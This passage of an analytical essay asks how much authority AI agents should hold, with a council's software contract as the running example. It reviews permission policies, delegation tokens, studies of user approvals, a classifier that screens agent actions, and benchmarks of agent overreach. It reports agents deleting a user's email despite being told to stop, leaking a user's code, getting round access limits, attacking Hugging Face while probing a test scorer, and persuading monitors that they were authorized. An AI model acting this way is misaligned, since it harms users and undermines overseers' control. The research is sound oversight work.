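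The model's assumptions are hard to meet with an AI agent. The council has to know the size and direction of the agent's bias, which it would need to estimate from past orders. The agent has to know the right amount exactly, but real agents make mistakes in both directions. Even with a bias of only 0.2, full freedom would be worse for the council than a fixed amount if the agent's spending had random errors with a standard deviation above about 0.21. The model also leaves out the option of asking someone, which the delegation envelope depends on. So the council can't use the formula to pick its own limit. But it can learn from the model that the limit should tighten as the agent's bias grows, and that a well-chosen limit may quite often stop the agent from spending what it prefers. With a bias of 0.2, the best cap does so in 40% of cases.

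### Making the rules bind

A model can break a rule that exists only in its instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and kept going when she told it to stop. To enforce the rule, other software has to check each action before it takes effect.

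Somebody first has to write the rule in a form that software can check. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes a policy with three tiers of authority. Its main example is a group of agents that prepare hospital patients for discharge. In the autonomous tier, the agents may read a patient's chart and compare medication lists without asking. In the advisory tier, they may draft discharge instructions, which a clinician has to approve. In the prohibited tier, they may never sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient or change standing medication orders, no matter who asks them to.

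The policy also has to say when the agents must stop. In the hospital example, they give up control if chart data has been missing for two hours. Arora and colleagues argue that leaving out such conditions is a common cause of runaway behaviour, because an agent with no stopping point may keep trying. They also want teams to justify using an agent by setting a target before they build it. The hospital's target is to cut discharge delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. Two experienced practitioners advised on the scheme, but nobody has yet tested it on a real system.

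In *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, Jonny Holmström (2026; not the economist above) shows why the tiers have to separate steps that look almost the same. In customer billing, reading an account, sending a reply and waiving a fee can all happen on one screen. His scheme might let an agent send a standard message about an invoice if the records match and there is no sign of fraud or hardship, but waiving the fee would still need a person. Because success at one step is weak evidence about the next, he treats every increase in autonomy as a new decision. He also requires managers to reapprove the arrangement after a model update or a change in billing policy, since old rules may no longer match current practice.

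Outsiders also need a way to check the rule. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes a signed grant that an agent can show to the services it deals with. The scheme extends OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets people give an app access to their calendar without sharing a password. The user logs in, registers the agent and signs a digital token that identifies both of them. The token can specify what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn it. The council's agent could carry a token that lets it request bids but not accept them. A supplier who had read the token would find it hard to claim that they reasonably believed the agent could sign.

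Most users can't write such limits in code, so the paper has them use ordinary language. A user might let an agent read and write the files of "projectAlpha" but keep it out of the financial folders. A language model turns the sentence into a formal rule, which the user reviews and corrects. Ordinary software can then enforce the rule even if someone tricks the agent. This method works better for resources than for tasks, because a computer can easily check whether an agent opened a folder but not whether it did only what "draft a financial report" requires. The method also relies on the user to notice mistakes in the formal rule, and people may approve the rule without reading it, as they may with other approvals.

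A signature can show which account issued a grant of authority and that nobody has altered the grant since, but it can't show that the signer had that authority to give.

### Passing authority down a chain

Tomašev and colleagues argue that an agent that hands part of its task to another agent should pass on only the permissions that part needs, never its full authority. If the council's agent used a second agent to check suppliers' references, the second agent would get read access to the list of bidders but no access to the signature account, so an attacker who took over the second agent couldn't sign anything. Tomašev and colleagues also want rules about which permissions an agent may pass on, because an agent can be good at its own work but bad at judging whether to trust another agent.

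Narrowing each grant doesn't limit the total. An agent with a budget of 1,000 could create five sub-agents and give each a budget of 900. Each would hold less than its parent, but together they could spend 4,500. This is the sequence problem spread over several agents, and they need a shared budget that falls whenever any of them spends.

Withdrawing authority from a chain of agents is also difficult. South describes two ways to narrow a grant as it moves down the chain. An agent can ask a central server for a narrower token each time, which is slower but makes the token easier to cancel. Or it can hold a token that it can narrow without contacting anyone. If the user then cancels the first agent's access, there is no clear and immediate way to cancel the tokens that other agents already hold. South calls this problem largely unsolved and suggests limiting how many operations each token allows.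 An expiry time offers less protection, since a fast agent can do a lot of damage in a few minutes.

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) see a further problem with ordinary tokens: their contents stay fixed once issued. They prefer a system that looks up the chain of delegations at every request and checks each delegation's conditions. An employee might let an agent read her email only while it is working inside the company's network. If the agent moves outside, its next request fails without anyone having to cancel the permission.

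*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* extends this idea. The principal sets a maximum, and the agent's authority at any moment depends on whether the evidence that justified it still applies. Suppose a firm tested a trading agent in calm markets and let it trade on its own. If the market then becomes chaotic, the tests are weak evidence of how the agent will behave, so the system might lower its trading limits or restrict it to making recommendations, even if neither the agent nor the written policy has changed. When new evidence supports the agent again, its authority can increase, up to the maximum.

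A delay between permission and action makes this harder to enforce. In the paper's example, the system authorizes an order under version 41 of the agent's authority, and the order waits in a queue. Before it goes out, the agent's trading limit falls and the system moves to version 42. The last checkpoint before the broker compares the two version numbers and rejects the old order. Scripted tests with a simulated broker checked this step, but they cover one domain, and the paper doesn't claim that the method prevents harm in general. The system also relies on people to declare in advance which evidence depends on which conditions. If nobody recorded that an agent's tests assumed a calm market, a crash might not reduce the agent's authority at all.

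### Whether people can write such rules

Yan tested whether ordinary people could use rules to control an agent. In August 2026, 121 US adults who didn't work in the software industry completed an online study, and 113 remained after preregistered exclusions. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11, and the other 7 went beyond the tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

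One group of participants approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest, including all 7 overreaching ones, to the participant. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
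|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when the participant saw a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked less overreach than either of the other groups. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who had to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the model's review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the larger gap remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rule-writers saw fewer prompts than people who had to approve each action, but Yan found no reliable saving in total time. Rule-writers felt about as much in control as the other groups.

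Participants mostly put off the decision, setting 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, 199 fell under "ask" rules and were sent back to the participants, who approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked the remaining 31. The "allow" and "never" rules together therefore blocked about two-thirds of the 46 overreaching actions they covered, while participants who received a prompt blocked only one-third. That comparison isn't a fair test of firm rules, because people who chose "never" may have been more cautious to begin with.

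Broad categories explain part of this. A "never" rule on spending would have stopped the assistant from booking an airport ride that the user had requested. But every action in the private-information category went beyond the tasks, so a "never" rule there wouldn't have blocked anything the tasks required, yet 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask". They couldn't know this when they set the rule, so it was reasonable to keep their options open.

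It is debatable whether the assistant exceeded its authority in these cases. The user was the principal, and a principal who approves a lounge pass has authorized it, even if the original task didn't include one. All 31 rule-writers who got a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight said yes, and they may simply have liked the idea. But some approvals look less considered. Before the task, participants had said what they wanted the assistant to do in particular situations. They later approved 24 of the 56 overreaching actions that matched an earlier answer of "never" and produced a prompt.

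The study also has weaknesses as evidence about real rules. Nobody's money or data was at risk, and the simulated day took only minutes, so a rule had little time to save effort. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them. The experiment compares three complete designs, so it can't show why people who wrote rules approved more. The rule writers were also ordinary users with only four coarse categories. A professional finance team writing detailed spending limits might do much better, but this study gives no evidence either way.

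Even a firm rule needs software that can recognize the actions it covers. Yan built a separate system in which a language model reads each tool's description and assigns the tool to categories such as deleting or spending. In a simulation of "never" rules, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Yan concludes that it isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. In the experiment with 113 participants, Yan assigned the categories by hand instead of using this system, so a real product might protect people less than the experiment did.

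Yan suggests helping people replace "ask" with something narrower. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the system could offer a rule that allows messages to that person but still requires approval for new recipients. For actions the user can undo, it could start a short countdown and go ahead unless the user cancels. Both ideas seem promising, but the study didn't test them.

### Cases nobody foresaw

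Nobody who writes a rule can foresee every case, and often the rule doesn't mention the one that comes up. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* suggests that a policy can require human approval for any resource it neither allows nor forbids. This is safe as long as people answer carefully, but a policy with many gaps will produce many prompts, and Yan's participants show that people may not do so.

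Because agents can come up with actions that nobody thought to list, Ibrahim and Li would limit the resources an agent can touch, to make gaps in the rules matter less. An agent that may edit proposals but not budgets can't change a budget, even by a method the rule's author never considered, though it can still ruin a proposal.

Asking by default doesn't help when a rule clearly covers a case but leads to the wrong action. Suppose the traveller in Armesto and Kolb's example has just resigned, and a colleague will attend the meeting instead. The trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the new fare is only 40 higher, so the agent holds a seat for someone who isn't going. A travel clerk who had heard the news would not have held it. The company can require that the traveller still work there, but it will probably find another missing condition later. Each addition also makes the policy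 longer and harder to check.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a related danger in chains of agents. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organizations, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If every agent in a chain passes on any request its rules permit, a small misunderstanding at the top can reach the bottom. They want agents to notice when a permitted request is unclear enough to question. An agent needs judgment to do this, and a written rule requiring judgment doesn't provide it.

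Supporters of rules can reply that human clerks also miss unusual cases, and that a written rule is at least easier to find and correct than a clerk's habit. A limit also contains the damage if the rule is wrong. In the resignation example, the company holds one seat for a while and then releases it. This is a good reply for low-stakes decisions that come up often, because the organization can learn from early mistakes and use the corrected rule many times.

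A written rule works less well for the council's software contract. The contract comes up for renewal once a year, and the bidders, prices and terms may all have changed since the last renewal. A rule precise enough to let the agent sign would have to specify how much to pay for better security, which new clauses to accept and what to do about a lapsed certificate. To write such a rule, the council would have to settle most of the questions an officer faces when approving the contract, and it might use the answers only once.

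## The view that agents should judge their own limits

An experienced officer renewing the council's contract wouldn't need a rule that detailed. She would know without being told that she may phone a bidder to check a price, that she should mention the lapsed certificate to her manager, and that somebody else has to sign. Some people think developers should train AI agents to judge their own limits in much the same way.

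### Inferring limits nobody wrote down

An agent that does useful work has to infer most of its limits, because users can't list everything it must not do. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a downloads folder doesn't add that it should leave the tax records alone, stay out of the shared drive and not email colleagues about duplicates. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* contrasts agents with older software, where an administrator's settings define exactly which actions are permitted. An agent gets much of its authority from ordinary sentences, which people can read in several ways.

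A good employee works out the limits from the purpose of the request, who owns what it affects, and whether the action can be undone. These cues still help in cases that a rule's author never considered. In the example of the traveller who resigned, the fare rule allowed the agent to hold a seat, but an agent that had seen the farewell email could ask whether the trip was still on. Judgment can also prevent needless questions. An agent required to ask before every deletion would have to ask even about a temporary file it had made a minute earlier.

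Examples adapted from Anthropic's log of incidents with its own agents show how the inference can go wrong. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a software project). The agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to cancel the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

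Anthropic calls an agent overeager if it understands the user's goal but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. An honest mistake comes from getting a fact wrong, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy. Better information about the system can prevent honest mistakes, but an overeager agent may have all the facts and still misjudge what the user allowed.

### What developers ask of their models

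OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by source. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's other rules, instructions from the developer who built the product, instructions from the user, and finally guidelines that context can override even without an explicit instruction. Text that a model finds in a web page, a file or the output of a tool has no authority unless a higher instruction gives it some. If a supplier's email told the council's agent to accept the new terms, the agent should treat this only as information about what the supplier wants.

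This ranking determines which of two conflicting instructions the model follows, but not how much an instruction allows it to do. OpenAI's guidance on that is looser. One of its examples is an assistant that deletes every file after a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, OpenAI wants the model to consider which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It also wants the model to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) adds that agents with incomplete instructions should fill in the details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. This is a reasonable way to get work done, but it leaves those details to the agent rather than the user.

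The ranking also depends on the channel an instruction arrives through, which may not reflect who is entitled to give it. The council's intern and its finance director both count as "user" if they type into the same window, so a model could follow the ranking perfectly and still take the intern's word on the contract. OpenAI acknowledges that a model running inside another company's application can't tell whether there is an end user separate from the developer. It also states that its released models don't yet fully match the document.

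Anthropic publishes a similar document, called a constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to consider what a conscientious professional would do in its position, which includes staying within the scope of its task and authorization. On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid waiting for an answer to every question, for instance by making reversible choices or doing other work in the meantime. It considers the moment before a destructive action an especially good time to stop and ask. This advice is sensible, but it leaves Claude to judge nearly every particular case.

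### When asking is worth the cost

An agent that can ask needs a way to decide when to ask. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analysed a simple version of this choice in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is.

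Suppose the council's agent finds a software subscription that looks unused. If nobody uses it, cancelling is worth +10 to the council. If a department still depends on it, cancelling is worth −30. The agent puts the chance that nobody uses it at 80%. If it cancels without asking, the expected value is:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

If it asks someone who knows the answer, that person will approve the cancellation in the good case and refuse it in the bad one, which is worth 0:

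0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Asking therefore gains 6, the expected loss it avoids (0.2 × 30). The agent should ask as long as the combined harm from the delay and the interruption is less than 6.

In general, let u be the value of the act to the person. The gain from asking is E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0), where E means the average over everything the agent thinks possible. If the person is well informed and decides in their own interest, this gain is never negative. It depends heavily on how unsure the agent is:

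| Chance that nobody uses the subscription | Best expected value without asking | Expected value if an informed person decides | Most that asking is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (leave it alone) | 5 | 5 |
| 75% | 0 (either choice) | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 90% | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Real people are less well informed than the person in this example. If someone approves good cancellations with probability g and bad ones with probability w, the expected value of asking is 8g − 6w. Approval rates from the experiments on human oversight give a rough idea of the effect, although the people in them were judging other kinds of actions. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 91.7% of legitimate requests and 55.0% of unsafe ones when they saw only a short description. At those rates, asking gains about 2.0 over acting alone. At their approval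 rates when they saw a statement of the consequence, the gain is about 3.4. Anthropic's paid testers approved 86.4% of the planted dangerous commands. If they also approved 97% of safe ones, asking gains only about 0.6, so even a small interruption might not be worthwhile.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly concluded that the less reliable a person is, the more uncertain a robot must be before it makes sense to defer to that person. An agent that asked about everything would therefore be misapplying the calculation, particularly if its questions tired people out and made their answers worse.

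### When the agent is already sure

The bottom row of the table shows the limit of this argument, which is that an agent certain of the right answer gains nothing by asking.

An agent can be too confident. Suppose it believes there is a 99% chance that nobody uses the subscription, when the correct figure is 80%. It will calculate that asking is worth 0.3. If asking costs 1, it will cancel without asking, and the council will be worse off by 5 on average than if the agent had asked. An agent that judges its own limits therefore needs to know how reliable its judgment is.

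But the problem remains even if the agent is right. Suppose it has read ten years of council minutes and can predict with certainty that the councillors would choose the more secure supplier. In the calculation, asking is useful only for learning what the principal wants, so this agent has no reason to ask. Yet if it signs the contract, nobody entitled to commit the council has done so, and no councillor has taken responsibility for the extra 8,000 a year.

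It seems better to settle who has authority first, and to use the calculation only for acts the agent already has the right to perform. One could instead try adding a penalty to the calculation for acting without authority. If the council valued its right to decide at 4, an act worth 10 would be worth only 6 when the agent did it unasked, and asking first, which lowers the value by 1, would be worthwhile again. But somebody has to set the penalty, and if the agent estimates it, the agent is again deciding how much the council's authority matters.

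This objection is much weaker for small, incidental acts. Implied authority in agency law already rests on a reasonable reading of the principal's wishes, so an agent that reads those wishes well enough comes close to having authority for such acts. The driver who buys petrol doesn't need a separate decision from the owner. An agent can rely on inference for much of its daily work, such as asking a bidder for a missing page, but not for a decision that the council has reserved for itself.

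### A second model that checks the first

Developers can have a separate model judge an agent's actions instead of relying on the agent's own judgment. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model called a classifier reviews actions before they take effect. It replaces most permission prompts, which users nearly always accepted.

Claude can read and search files without the classifier's approval. It can also edit files inside the current project without approval, since users can review and undo those edits. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and attempts to delegate work to another agent. A fast first check answers only yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second check reasons through the case.

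The classifier's instructions distinguish actions that relate to the user's goal from actions the user authorized. Whatever the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, "Clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an order. More than twenty default rules list what to block, such as destroying data, disabling logs, using credentials the agent happened to find, and changing shared systems. Users can add rules or exceptions and name the services they trust.

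Anthropic shows the classifier only the user's messages and Claude's actions, leaving out Claude's explanations and the results that tools return. An agent that could explain itself might persuade the classifier that the user had "implicitly approved" something. When Anthropic tested a version that included the explanations and results, it was worse at catching overeager actions. Using a separate classifier partly meets DeBardeleben's demand that the process proposing an action shouldn't also be its only approver, although one company built both models and they may share some blind spots.

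When one agent hands work to another, the second agent receives the task as if a user had written it, so anything in the task looks authorized. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task when Claude hands it over, while it is still clear from the record that Claude chose it.

If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands the decision to a person, or stops if nobody is available.

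Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions: 10,000 tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks together | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

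Adding a second check lets more bad actions through but blocks far fewer harmless ones. Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 are overeager. The first check alone would stop about 9 of them and wrongly block around 850 harmless actions. Both checks together would stop about 8 and wrongly block around 40. Many users would probably turn the system off if they faced 850 false alarms.

The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, it might have taken "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The hard part therefore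 seems to be working out what a person has authorized, even for a model dedicated to that task.

An outside stress test produced much worse numbers. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the testers wrote 128 prompts around four software maintenance jobs, varying how specific the request was, how much damage an error could do and how risky the action was. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that should have been blocked, or 81.0%. Some of the missed actions never went to the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70.3% of the bad actions it did check. The prompts deliberately included vague requests, and another Claude model did most of the labelling, with people verifying its work. The result is a poor estimate of the error rate in ordinary use, but it suggests that the 17% figure depends heavily on the cases tested.

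Anthropic's evidence from real use is more favourable. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic no longer relies on judgment alone. It designed the classifier never to approve sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

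### Testing agents on real oversteps

AuthorizationBench, the test built from documented cases of agents overstepping, measures what agents do when no outside check stops them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, published in October 2026, describes its 286 tasks, 44 taken directly from the real cases and 242 variations on them. Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of specific acts that the user did not authorize. In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why some code won't compile and lets it consult a forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the correct fix, but it first exceeds its authority by posting the user's sensitive code to the forum from the user's account.

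An agent could always finish the job properly, but nothing technical prevented it from overstepping. It could also contact a simulated user, who replied only when asked and refused any proposed overstep. The researchers ran every task on four models, each with low and high reasoning effort, inside three frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools). Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs.

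Completing the task was no guide to staying in scope. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed, and across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework, the completion rate had no correlation with the rate of overstepping. The other main comparisons were:

| Comparison | Rate of overstepping | Statistically reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% | No |
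| Overstep causes direct harm or causes none | 17.9% or 20.8% | No |
| Malicious injection or benign pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% | Yes |
| Agent asked the user before finishing or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% | Yes, but only an association |

More reasoning did not reliably improve the agents' judgment, and the average does not show that models changed in opposite directions. With more reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less (13.9%, down from 17.0%), while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more (19.6%, up from 16.2%). Extra reasoning may help an agent notice a limit, but it may equally help it justify going past one.

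Malicious injections are planted texts that order the agent to overstep or forge someone's approval. Benign pressures arise in ordinary office work, such as an old instruction that still seems to apply, an urgent item next to the one the user mentioned, or a colleague with no authority who explains why it would be kind to go further. The researchers compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure, and all four models overstepped more under benign pressure. Developers have put a lot of work into making models resist attacks, which may explain part of the difference. For the council, this suggests that a friendly officer from another department who says "just get it signed" could be at least as great a risk as a dishonest supplier.

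Agents asked the user something before finishing in 31.8% of runs. The odds of overstepping were about 40% lower in those runs, after adjusting for the model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area. The data can't show that agents should simply ask more. An agent may ask when a limit is easy to notice, and such tasks would go better anyway. In 313 runs the agent both asked a question and overstepped, and in 214 of those it first asked after the first overstep, too late to prevent it. Claude Sonnet 5 also asked in more runs at high effort than at low effort, yet overstepped more often. The simulated user was scripted to refuse every overstep, while the people in Yan's experiment approved many of them.

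A single run also understates the risk for someone who uses an agent repeatedly. The researchers ran every combination three times on 30 of the tasks. Agents completed the task within their authority in 75.7% of single runs, but did so all three times in only 63.6% of cases.

The test has several weaknesses. It counts only the oversteps on each task's list, so agents may have gone too far in ways it missed. The tasks lasted at most about five minutes or 35 steps, much less than a contract renewal. A model did the scoring, and a person who checked 100 runs agreed with it about overstepping in 97. In one disagreement, an agent that was supposed to send a performer's show dates to a booking agent also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The person counted this as overstepping, but the model didn't.

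### Stated and unstated limits

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave when the user does state the limits. Each of its 76 programming scenarios had two versions, identical except that one included a statement of what the user consented to. In Claude Code running the GLM-4.6 model, agents overstepped in 0.0% of scenarios with the statement and 17.1% without it. With Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 3.9% and 15.8%.

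This suggests that agents mostly respect a limit they can read and have more trouble with one they have to infer, and that a test which spells out the limits may only measure whether the agent can read them. But the effect was much smaller in the main set of 500 scenarios, where the wording, the files and other features varied at the same time. For the two models whose results Qu and colleagues broke down, scenarios with no stated limit and those with an explicit one differed by about 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. They treat the larger set as the better guide to the average. Stating the limits probably helps, but it is unlikely to remove the problem.

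The main set produced about 7,500 runs on four coding products and six models. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old backup with the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four products deleted the passwords.

The rates varied a great deal between products, even with the same model inside:

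| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (asks before continuing) | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |

Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to how freely each product lets the model act. OpenHands completed about as many tasks as the others, so asking doesn't seem to have held it back, though it had twice as long per task and the figures leave out runs that timed out. The products also differ in their instructions and tools, so it is hard to attribute the gap to asking alone. In AuthorizationBench, a later version of OpenHands did only slightly better than the other two frameworks, with agents overstepping in 18.1% of runs compared with 19.6% and 19.7%. The advantage may depend on the settings or the kind of task.

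Qu and colleagues tested the products with their permission checks disabled, so the Claude Code figures describe neither manual approval nor auto mode. They scored the runs with fixed rules, which were somewhat harsh. In a sample of 50 runs, the rules flagged 25 as overeager, and human reviewers agreed on 19 of those 25. The scoring also requires a list of forbidden acts written beforehand, so it can't be used where nobody can write one, which is where an agent's judgment matters most.

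### Reports from the developers

The benchmarks consist of short, artificial tasks, but developers have reported more serious cases from their own testing. OpenAI describes a model on a long task that got around restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and posted its work to a public code repository. The company concluded that blocking or approving individual actions is not enough for agents that work for hours or days.

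In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. The number of agents involved suggests a weakness in the comparison with a good employee. A colleague may well object when one employee misjudges her authority, but many agents running on the same model can make the same misjudgment at once.

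OpenAI paused training after its agents probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). A leading developer thus found the problem serious enough to hold back a product, though these cases come from testing and training and don't show how often a council's agent would overstep.

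People who favour training can reply that developers have only recently begun to measure this skill and that models could improve quickly. AuthorizationBench offers some support for this, since its best combination overstepped in 10.5% of runs, less than half the rate of the worst. But agents that completed more tasks were no better at staying within their authority, which suggests that developers will have to train for it specifically. Even if training teaches an agent to recognize that the council's contract needs someone's decision, the agent would still have to find out who at the council is entitled to make it.

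## The view that full records can replace prior permission

The person entitled to approve the council's contract might be on holiday when the agent is ready to sign. People who think full records can replace prior permission would let the agent sign and have the council check the record later. This is reasonable for many of the smaller things an agent does in a day, but few would defend it for a contract worth 50,000 a year.

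### The case for acting first

Undoing an agent's occasional mistakes can take less time than approving every action in advance. Suppose an agent that tidies a downloads folder puts the wrong file in the trash 2% of the time, and the user needs three minutes to get it back. Fixing mistakes then takes an average of 3.6 seconds per file. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 16.3 seconds to answer even the shortest approval prompts, so asking about each file would take more than four times as long. A person who checks afterwards can also see what the agent did, instead of judging a description of what it plans to do.

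Complaints can further reduce the amount of checking needed. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress checks a sample of agencies' actions for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups check decisions, complain and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress has good reason to prefer fire alarms, because with patrols it spends much of its time on decisions nobody objects to and can miss harmful ones outside the sample. A council could similarly leave most of its agent's emails unread and give every bidder an easy way to object.

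Some experienced users of agents already work roughly this way. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user steps in.) Anthropic concludes that users can oversee an agent without approving every action if they can intervene when it matters.

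Anthropic also had its model Claude classify 998,481 actions by agents that other organizations had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, if an organization's agents took 10,000 actions a month, about 80 would appear irreversible. Answering a short prompt about every action would take about 45 hours. Answering a fuller prompt about only those 80, at the 33 seconds each that Hossain and colleagues measured, would take about 44 minutes.

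Keeping records also takes very little time. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that intercepts each action before it runs, checks it against a policy and writes a signed record. The software added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action.

These are good arguments for not asking about every file, but Anthropic's figures are weaker evidence for relying on records alone. A user who is watching the agent can interrupt a long coding task but not an email that is sent in a second. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have just changed a setting they disliked. The extra interruptions may reflect harder tasks. About 80% of the actions in the larger sample came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, so the share of irreversible actions might be higher without safeguards.

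### Mistakes that nobody reports

The calculation about downloads assumes that the user notices every mistake in time. If the user notices only half of the wrongly deleted files before the trash empties, and replacing a lost file takes an hour, mistakes take up about 38 seconds per file on average, more than twice as long as asking. The case for acting first therefore depends on how often people notice mistakes in time as well as on how often agents make them.

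Complaints reveal the mistakes that somebody notices and has a reason to report. If the council's agent overpays a supplier by 3%, the supplier won't complain and residents will probably never know. A bidder whose offer the agent misfiled may assume that it lost fairly. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe scholars of Congress as divided over a similar problem. Some think that officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, so delegating to them amounts to abdication, while others assume that oversight is enough.

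The comparison with Congress is also limited because Congress gives an agency its powers by statute before any fire alarm can go off. The alarm helps Congress find out whether the agency misused those powers, but it doesn't grant them. An AI agent that signs a contract without authority is more like an office that starts issuing licences before any law allows it to.

### Why a log does not confer authority

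Authority comes from something the principal says or does, and the American Law Institute defines actual authority as of the moment the agent acts. An agent's own software usually produces its log, and people at the council might not read it until later.

Suppose the log contains the entry "Contract signed 14:02, approved by finance director". This is fairly good evidence that the agent signed the contract. If the agent wrote the entry, it is much weaker evidence that the director approved, because the agent may have misread a friendly message as consent. Even if the entry is accurate, the agent's authority to sign came from the director and doesn't depend on what the log contains.

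Who made a record sometimes matters in law, too. When a statute requires written proof of an agent's authority to make a contract, the principal must have signed that proof. Under the American Law Institute's rules, the contract generally doesn't bind the principal without the signed document, even if the agent kept careful notes.

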